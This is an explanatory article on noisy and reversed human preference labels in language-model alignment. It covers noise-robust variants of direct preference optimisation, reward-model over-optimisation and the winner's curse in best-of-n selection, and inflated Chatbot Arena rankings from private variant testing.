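How often raters agree with themselves helps to explain why they disagree with each other. Suppose every rater leans towards one answer in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. A rater who judges the pair twice then gives the same verdict 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two raters also agree 68% of the time if they lean the same way, and 32% of the time if they lean opposite ways. Opposite leanings on only about 14% of pairs would lower agreement to Anthropic's 63%. In this example, 32 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement would exist even if everyone leaned the same way, though a developer might attribute the disagreement to conflicting values.

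This is only an illustration, because the 68% and the 63% come from different people doing different tasks. A developer would need both figures for the same raters and the same pairs.

### Noise or real disagreement

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. When *Safe RLHF* asked crowdworkers about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose from 61.7% to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The raters had apparently been weighing the two aims differently. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of summary comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can correct misreadings, but it can also pressure people into agreeing.

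Other disagreement may reflect real differences in preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked at two datasets with several raters per pair, setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Wu cites this work as evidence that systematic factors cause much of the disagreement. But if each person judged a pair only once, a split vote could come from raters with firm opposing views or from raters who would answer differently if asked again.

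Personalised models offer an indirect test of whether people differ in stable ways. If they do, a model tuned to one person's past ratings should please that person more than a pooled model tuned to everybody's. In the PRISM follow-up, participants chose the personalised model's first answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, and rated the personalised one only 1.46 points higher out of 100. Stable differences between people therefore seem to have mattered little there. But PRISM had only about 45 scores per person, which may be too few to learn someone's taste. Li and colleagues found that personalising models improved predictions of harm ratings, where values probably matter more.

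This uncertainty makes filtering risky. Li and colleagues found that raters who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm scores, so a filter that favours strict raters could remove more of these raters. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so their filter probably wouldn't exclude any of these groups as a whole. It would still exclude lenient raters, and a developer would need some other reason to think they are wrong.

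Which raters remain in a dataset can affect everyone else. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting samples of PRISM participants choose one model for the whole population. When only men chose, the other participants tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative sample would have chosen.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI found that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence choices were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help. Combining three raters' choices on each pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters' errors had been independent and all pairs equally hard, the figure would have been about 81%, so the raters probably shared some errors or found some pairs much harder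 than others.

That experiment filtered raters by their agreement with other people, not by the consistency of their own choices. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing raters who contradict themselves, or giving them less weight in training, produces a better reward model.

They recommend building repeats into new datasets. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per person and adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge an individual rater, but this seems too few. With 20 repeats, someone who really agrees with themselves 68% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 48% to 88%. A filter based on so few repeats would remove many people by chance, although the pooled repeats would still show how noisy the dataset is as a whole.

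## Training language models on deliberately reversed preferences

Asking raters the same question more than once can show how often they contradict themselves, but not which of their choices were mistakes or how much the mistakes harm a model. To measure the harm, researchers add mistakes deliberately. They swap the preferred and rejected outputs in a known share of a dataset's paired comparisons, train a language model on the result, and measure how much worse it is than a model trained on the original data.

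Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no reward model, so it is practical to repeat the training at many reversal rates.

### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO has the same aim as RLHF, to maximise the average score minus τ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best possible model for this aim produces each answer with a probability proportional to

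starting probability × exp(score / τ)

We can therefore work out an answer's score from the change in its probability:

score = τ × log(new probability / starting probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The score gap m between the winner and the loser is

m = τ × [log(new / starting probability of the winner) − log(new / starting probability of the loser)]

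DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m)))

Suppose τ is 0.1, and training has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's. Then m is 0.14, which gives the winner a 53% chance of being chosen. As in any Bradley-Terry fit, each label pushes m upwards with a strength equal to the predicted chance of the opposite choice. A reversed label on an easy pair therefore produces one of the strongest pushes in the dataset.

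### What random reversal does

Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and a researcher reverses a random fraction e of the labels. The labels then favour A in a fraction (1 − e) × 0.9 + e × 0.1 of the comparisons.

| Labels reversed | A wins | Inferred score gap | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
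| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

At any flip rate below 50%, A still wins more often than B, though by a smaller margin. At 50% the labels are random and contain no information. The last column follows a bound that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived in *Provably Robust DPO* for a simplified class of models. The number of comparisons needed for a given quality grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², slowly at first and then very fast as e approaches 50%.

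In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter model to write summaries and chat replies. They treated a larger model's choices as correct and corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

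Later papers often quote the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only near the top of the range of noise rates. Real datasets may be less noisy than that. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices counted as noisy, though these include disagreements that may not be mistakes.

They also reported that the type of noise made little difference. They compared reversals at a fixed rate, reversals that were more likely on close pairs, and reversals caused by random errors in the judge's scores. All three were random, so the result doesn't extend to a bias that many raters share. Keeping the model closer to its starting point generally didn't help, but removing low-confidence pairs helped with some types of noise.

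### Correcting for a known reversal rate

If a developer knows the reversal rate, they can change the loss to compensate. Let C be the loss on the correct label and W the loss on the wrong one. We want to combine the loss on the given label, multiplied by a, with the loss on its reverse, multiplied by b, so that the result averages to C. The combination equals aC + bW when the given label is correct and aW + bC when it is reversed, so its average is

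[(1 − e)a + eb] × C + [(1 − e)b + ea] × W

This equals C if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving for a and b gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the given label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

For example, if the model gives the truly better answer a 90% chance, C is 0.105 and W is 2.303. With 20% of labels reversed, the corrected loss is −0.627 when the label is correct and 3.035 when it is reversed. The corrected loss is unbiased because its average, 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, is the same as the loss with clean labels.

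Individual pairs now vary a lot, however. The standard deviation that reversals add to the corrected loss is

|m| × √(e(1 − e)) / (1 − 2e)

which is about 1.5 in this example and would be 5.4 if 40% of labels were reversed. More data averages out this variation, but the correction can't recover information that the reversals destroyed.

The formula also simplifies to the ordinary DPO loss minus m × e/(1 − 2e), so the correction adds a constant push towards the labelled winner, whether or not the label is right. This extra push is 1/3 at a reversal rate of 20% and 2 at 40%, while the ordinary DPO push never exceeds 1. The extra pushes help on average because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, but when a label is reversed, they push the model harder towards the wrong output.

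### Guessing the rate wrong

In practice the developer has to guess e. With enough data on a pair, the corrected loss settles on a predicted chance of

0.5 + (observed share − 0.5) / (1 − 2 × assumed rate)

If the observed share is 74% and the true reversal rate is 20%, correcting for that rate gives the correct share of 90%. Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, so a guess of 10% gives only 80%. Assuming too high a rate turns ordinary preferences into near-certainties, and a guess of 25% gives 98%. A guess of 30% gives 110%, which is impossible, so the score gap keeps growing as training continues.

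An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one: (1 − e) × the loss on the given label + e × the loss on the reversed label. This keeps the model from becoming too confident but shrinks the gap further. In the example, the predicted chance would fall from 74% to 64%.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared robust, conservative and ordinary DPO on film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, treating a sentiment classifier's ratings as correct. With 40% of the labels reversed, robust DPO reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. On the same partly reversed labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

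The researchers also trained on Anthropic's HH dataset of human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, without adding any errors. Of the four reversal rates they tried, 10% worked best. With Llama 2, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. This is evidence that robust DPO helps on real choices, but it doesn't show that 10% of those choices were wrong, because the researchers picked the rate that best predicted other choices from the same dataset.

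Robust DPO has done less well in newer comparisons. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) trained three models on UltraFeedback without reversing any labels and tested each on seven benchmarks. Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO in only seven of the 21 tests and conservative DPO in three. UltraFeedback's preferences come from an AI model, so these results are weak evidence about human mistakes, but they show that assuming noise can hurt performance.

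### When some pairs are more error-prone than others

A single reversal rate treats an obvious choice between two short answers like a difficult one between two long essays. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate rate for each pair. If p is the model's predicted chance of the recorded choice without errors, they take the chance of seeing it in the data to be

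(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p)

A logistic regression predicts e, the probability that a pair's recorded choice is reversed, from the two answers' lengths, their scores, and how improbable their text is under the language model. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. A pair with an estimated e of 0.5 has no influence on the language model, and if the estimate is above 0.5, the model is trained to prefer the answer recorded as rejected.

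Xu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of the HH data in which the preferred answer is usually much better than the other. They reversed up to 40% of the labels, using the pairs' features to choose which to reverse. With 40% reversed, a one-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO predicted the clean UltraFeedback labels 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy was 47.7% with robust DPO and 70.8% with the new method. On HH_Golden, the figures were 58.6%, 56.8% and 98.8%.

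The researchers made the test easier than real data. They reversed every pair whose features scored above a threshold on a logistic formula, a kind of rule that real raters may not follow, and then used a logistic regression to find the reversals, although they restricted the regression to length so that it couldn't match the formula exactly.

Models that predicted preferences more accurately didn't always give better answers. As the reversal rate on UltraFeedback rose from 20% to 40%, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 51.9%, but its win rate against the starting model rose from 56.4% to 64.4%. At 40%, the new method's win rate was 69.8%, so its lead over ordinary DPO was much smaller in win rate than in accuracy. With no added errors, the new method predicted labels better than ordinary DPO (73.1% against 68.2%), but its win rate was about the same.

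### Estimating which raters to trust

If several people judge each pair, their disagreements provide more information than a single label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses these disagreements to estimate each rater's reliability with a statistical method from 1979.

The method starts with a provisional verdict on every pair. It then estimates how often each rater says "A is better", "B is better" or "tie" for each possible true verdict. Next it recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

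Suppose a rater who is right 80% of the time picks A, and two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and nobody can declare a tie, the odds in favour of A are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.8

so A is better with a probability of 64%, although most of the raters chose B.

Huang and colleagues drop tied pairs and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair counts only about 1.7 times as much as one that splits three to two. Estimating raters' reliability helped more than this weighting did, perhaps partly because it identified more ties. It classed 29% of pairs as ties in one dataset and 32% in the other, compared with about 12% for simple voting.

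These experiments used real disagreements between people, with no artificial reversals. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, and the experiments used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The table gives win rates against older GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and Arena-Hard.

| Model and training data | Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary DPO | With estimated reliability |
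|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiPref | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.3 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 36.9 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
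| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | Arena-Hard | 74.4 | 74.8 | 76.9 |

The method improved on ordinary DPO in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by two or three points. On HelpSteer2, though, two of the four results were still below the model's score before training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first score listed for every pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on. Each of these "raters" may combine scores from several people, which makes it harder to tell what the method learned about reliability.

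Reliability here means agreement with the estimated verdict, so a rater with unusual but firm views can look unreliable. Some of the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged to people who had judged very few pairs. Such scores rest on too little data, as do assessments of a rater based on too few repeated questions.

### Estimating which comparisons to trust

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a label can only be checked against what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, compares each pair's score gap with the recent average. If the gap strongly supports the label, training mostly follows the label. If the gap strongly contradicts it, training leans towards the opposite choice. If the gap is near the average, training treats the pair more like a tie.

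Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, are more selective, giving each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. They model the probability of the recorded choice as w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p). This is Xu and colleagues' formula with w in place of 1 − e, except that each comparison has its own weight and no regression is needed to predict it. A comparison counts as in ordinary DPO when w = 1, has no influence when w = 0.5, and counts in reverse when w = 0.

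Training begins with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then lowers the weight of any label that conflicts strongly enough with the model's predictions, continues training with the new weights, and repeats. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at exactly 1. With Luo and colleagues' settings for language models, no weight could fall below about 0.54, so the method almost ignored suspicious labels but never reversed them.

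The test used 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unaltered labels. Robust DPO and conservative DPO were given the true reversal rate.

| Method | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
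| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The two newest methods apparently performed no worse when almost a third of the labels were wrong, but it is unclear how much of this came from detecting which labels were wrong. Reliability-weighted DPO lowered the weight of about 30% of the reversed pairs, and also of 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO performed as well, but when Luo and colleagues recalculated its corrections for the final model, the corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also predicted the clean labels slightly less accurately than ordinary DPO. Something else about how these methods train models may make the models' answers more appealing to the judge.

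The results also depended on training for long enough. The models in the table were trained for two passes over the data. With only one pass, reliability-weighted DPO's win rate fell from 48.8% with no reversals to 31.6% with 30% of preferences reversed, and PLC-DPO's fell almost as far.

Even a perfect model couldn't identify every reversed label. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible guess from that label alone is wrong with probability

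1 / (1 + exp(|score gap|))

People choose the worse answer 10% of the time when the gap is 2.2, and 40% of the time when it is 0.4. A surprising choice on a pair as close as the second could easily be honest.

### Mistakes that raters share

Almost all of these experiments add errors that are random or follow a rule the researchers chose. Real errors can be biased in one direction, as may have happened with the two reactor requests in PluriHarms. If most raters tend to choose long answers, a training method can't determine from the choices alone whether they really value length.

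Methods that estimate which raters or labels to trust can also go wrong when raters share a bias. In Huang and colleagues' method, the few raters who don't share it look unreliable because they disagree with the rest. In Luo and colleagues' method, a model that has learned the bias will treat labels that contradict it as unreliable. Xu and colleagues' regression uses features that stay the same when the two answers swap places, so it can learn that people make more mistakes when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one.

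Luo and colleagues simulated this problem by reversing labels mainly in pairs with a particular irrelevant feature. They measured the angle between the true direction of people's preferences and the direction each method learned, where 0° would be perfect. With clean labels the error was about 9°. With 10% of the labels reversed, it was 16° for ordinary DPO and 14° for reliability-weighted DPO. At 40% it was about 58° for both, and robust DPO did no better. When they reversed labels at random instead, robust DPO estimated the strength of people's preferences better than ordinary DPO did. It didn't improve the estimate of their direction, which random errors hadn't distorted.

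*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) includes a more realistic version of this test on Anthropic's HH data. The researchers reversed pairs according to length to create a bias towards shorter answers, and their method predicted the clean labels better than other noise-resistant methods did. They could test this because they had the original labels, but a developer whose raters share a bias usually has no clean labels to test against.

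In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) found what they consider significant noise in the HH data, and several training methods worked better without the suspect pairs. This is encouraging evidence from real data, but better average performance doesn't prove that every removed choice was a mistake, since some may have come from people with less common preferences.

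Outside information about raters' abilities could help. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater can be expected to judge a given answer. For instance, someone who can't check a medical claim would have less influence on how the model scores medical accuracy. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than models trained with existing methods. The developer still needs to know what each rater can judge, and may not be able to learn this from the choices alone.

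## Picking the best of n when the judge makes mistakes

A reward model trained on flawed choices can also select outputs directly, by picking the highest-scoring of n candidates. A larger n gives it more excellent answers to choose from, but also more poor ones that it scores too highly.

### A scorer that stands in for people

Finding when the second effect outweighs the first would take a huge number of human judgements, because people would have to assess the winners at every value of n. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model. It had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

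The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then picked the best of n new answers, and the gold scorer measured the winner's true quality. Since the labels contained no noise, the proxies' mistakes came only from their limited size and data.

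As n grew, the proxy's score for the winner kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is over-optimisation. The gold score's gain over an ordinary answer followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected outputs have moved from the model's ordinary ones. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made them. For best-of-n, it equals

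log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, we can rank all possible outputs by the judge's score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary output is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls at rank u with density n × u^(n−1), because any of the n candidates could be the winner and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of the log of this density, log n + (n − 1) log u, over winning outputs. Log u averages −1/n for the winner, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, however accurate the judge is.

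The formula is exact only if ties never occur. If a model gives only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 for n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) therefore lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows examples in which the true divergence levels off.

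The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration.

| n | Divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates here. It then declines slowly, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. The gain wouldn't fall to zero until n reached about 200 billion.

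Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, and it still fit. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so more selection was possible before the gold score began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model to write the answers hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

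Reinforcement learning against the same proxies also led to over-optimisation, though it moved the model much further from its starting point for a similar gain. Penalising this divergence, the standard precaution in RLHF, worked no better in this experiment than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment measured the gap between the proxies and the gold scorer. Human raters introduce a second gap, between what they choose and what is actually good.

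### The winner's curse

Part of the shortfall arises even if the judge is unbiased. Suppose 16 candidates have true qualities drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score for each candidate is its true quality plus an independent error from the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.

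Its true quality averages only 1.25. A candidate can get a high score by being good or by being lucky, and the winner has usually been both. In general,

expected true quality = average + (score − average) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance)

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the winner's apparent lead is luck. This effect is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize's value the most.

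Selection is still worthwhile in this example. A random candidate would have an average quality of 0, and even an error-free judge's pick would average only 1.77. The judge's errors lower the average quality of the pick by about half a unit, much less than the gap of 1.25 between the winner's score and its true quality. The flawed judge's pick would beat a new random candidate about 83% of the time, compared with 94% for the error-free judge's pick.

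The developer could correct the forecast by halving every score, but the same candidate would still win. To change the choice, the developer would need to know which scores are less reliable and shrink those more.

The winner's curse alone can't explain why the gold score fell. With normally distributed errors, the winner's expected quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than its proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons. A proxy that learned to reward length would then overrate very long answers, and a larger pool is more likely to include some.

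### Rare but huge errors

Rare errors can also erase the gain if they are large enough. Suppose the judge in the same example also overrates one candidate in 100, regardless of its quality, by amounts that vary widely and far exceed all other differences. If the pool contains any such candidates, the one with the largest error wins, and its expected quality is only average.

| Candidates | Winner's score, ordinary errors only | True quality, ordinary errors only | True quality, with rare huge errors |
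|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

With 16 candidates, the judge makes no huge error 85% of the time, so most of the gain remains. It almost always makes at least one when there are 1,000 candidates, and the answer it picks is then no better than a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. They ask what happens to the average true quality of answers whose score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average true quality falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors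 are independent and have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, it rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

The researchers also checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. The distribution was less clear for one of the reward models when it scored random strings of tokens. They then used an optimisation method to search for text with an extreme score. The highest-scoring text they found got 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the chat model's usual output, and the chat model would almost never have written it.

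This is reassuring about ordinary best-of-n, but a sample of 16,000 can easily miss errors that occur once in 100,000 answers. The true quality of the answers was unknown, so the test could measure only their scores, not the errors in those scores. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of quality, in which case even light tails don't guarantee a good result.

### What more comparisons can buy

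A developer can reduce the judge's errors by collecting more human choices. The 2022 experiment found that more data helped but produced no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given request with probability p. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

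σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

There are two limits because either the allowed divergence K or the number of comparisons M can be the constraint. A small K prevents the developer from strongly favouring the best answers. With few comparisons, the developer is ignorant of most answers, since M comparisons involve at most 2M of them. Even someone who knew the exact quality of those answers could only pick the best relevant one, and the best of N normal draws lies at most σ × √(2 log N) above average.

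Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers comes within a constant factor of this limit. The same growth rate holds when the choices contain Bradley-Terry noise. They recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The formula implies sharply diminishing returns from more data. When data is the limit, the gain grows roughly with √(log M), so doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion, for example.

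To test the trend, they repeated the 2022 design with newer models. The gold scorer was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had them select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any n.

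With noise-free labels, a √(log M) curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a √M curve and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A log M curve explained 99.0% for that proxy, too close to 99.2% to separate the two, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies.

For the noisy version, they drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, mostly on pairs with similar scores. They then trained the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies without the losses developed to correct for reversed labels. The √(log M) curve now explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract. For the smaller proxy, log M fitted slightly better. The trend therefore seems to hold under random noise, but a good fit doesn't show how much the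 noise reduced quality, because noise could lower every point on the curve without changing its shape.

Two features of the test limit what developers can learn from it. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, at 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the greater variety of prompts. The researchers also used the gold scores to find the best n, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't do.

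In both the new theory and the 2022 curve, the gain at first grows with the square root of the divergence. After that, the 2022 curve falls, while the new limit levels off. These results are compatible because the limit describes the best possible use of the data, and the 2022 curve describes what happens when a developer keeps selecting with an imperfect proxy. Aouad and colleagues also give a rule for how the peak depends on data, which the earlier work lacked.

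### A pool with nothing good in it

Even a perfect judge can't pick a good answer that isn't in the pool, so no n is large enough if the model never gives one. If the model gives a good answer once in 1,000 tries, a pool of 16 contains at least one 1.6% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 candidates to raise the chance to 95%.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, call this property coverage. They measure it with a number C, which is large when an ideal model would often give answers that the actual model rarely gives. If the ideal model always gave one particular answer and the actual model gave it once in 1,000 tries, C would be 1,000. They prove that in the worst case every selection method falls short of the ideal by at least

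¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary outputs. A reward model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about rare answers, so poor coverage makes its errors more damaging.

For best-of-n itself, they prove an upper limit on the shortfall. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and measuring quality on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

C/n + ε × √n

The first term is the risk that the pool contains nothing good enough, and the second is the risk that the judge picks badly. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.67 at n = 16, 0.19 at n = 160 and 0.33 at n = 1,000.

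Whether best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any other method depends on the measure of success. Huang and colleagues find that, for average quality, best-of-n is close to optimal only under strict coverage, where no answer is much likelier under the ideal model than under the actual one. Otherwise, if the judge's error is ε, the shortfall of best-of-n can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while that of the best method is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, more than four times as large as ε. Their alternative method limits how strongly it favours high-scoring answers, and its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

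Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by measuring its win rate, the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the selected answer. A terrible answer lowers average quality a lot but counts as only one loss in the win rate. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block also note that in the earlier paper's experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated alternative, in quality or in the number of samples it needed.

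Win rate suits a system trained on paired comparisons, because these show little about how much better one answer is than another. But it is a poor measure when one very bad answer could do serious harm.

Best-of-n can still fail under either measure if n is too large. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block suggest choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of the pool instead of always taking the top scorer. In the earlier example with rare huge errors, the top 50 of 1,000 candidates would include about ten that the judge had hugely overrated. A random choice from the 50 would avoid the overrated ones 80% of the time, and its true quality would average about 1.2, compared with about 0 for the top scorer. With this method, generating more candidates does no harm, but the developer still has to decide what fraction to keep.

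The judge's scores don't help a developer choose n. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers from three language models. As n increased, the judge's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A developer who watched only the score would have kept increasing n. Checking some of the chosen answers independently, as one can with mathematics problems, would reveal the decline.

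### Choosing among private chatbot variants

The candidates can also be entire models, with people as the judges. On the voting site Chatbot Arena, companies can test several unreleased variants and release the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n, like a user picking one image out of four, except that each candidate's score comes from thousands of votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had 27 private variants in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

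They argue that publishing only the best variant's score inflates the rankings through the winner's curse. Their figures for the size of the effect are inconsistent. In a summary box, they report that testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in the main text they report that 20 variants raised it by about 50. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and 50 points means 57%.

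They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. In another test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

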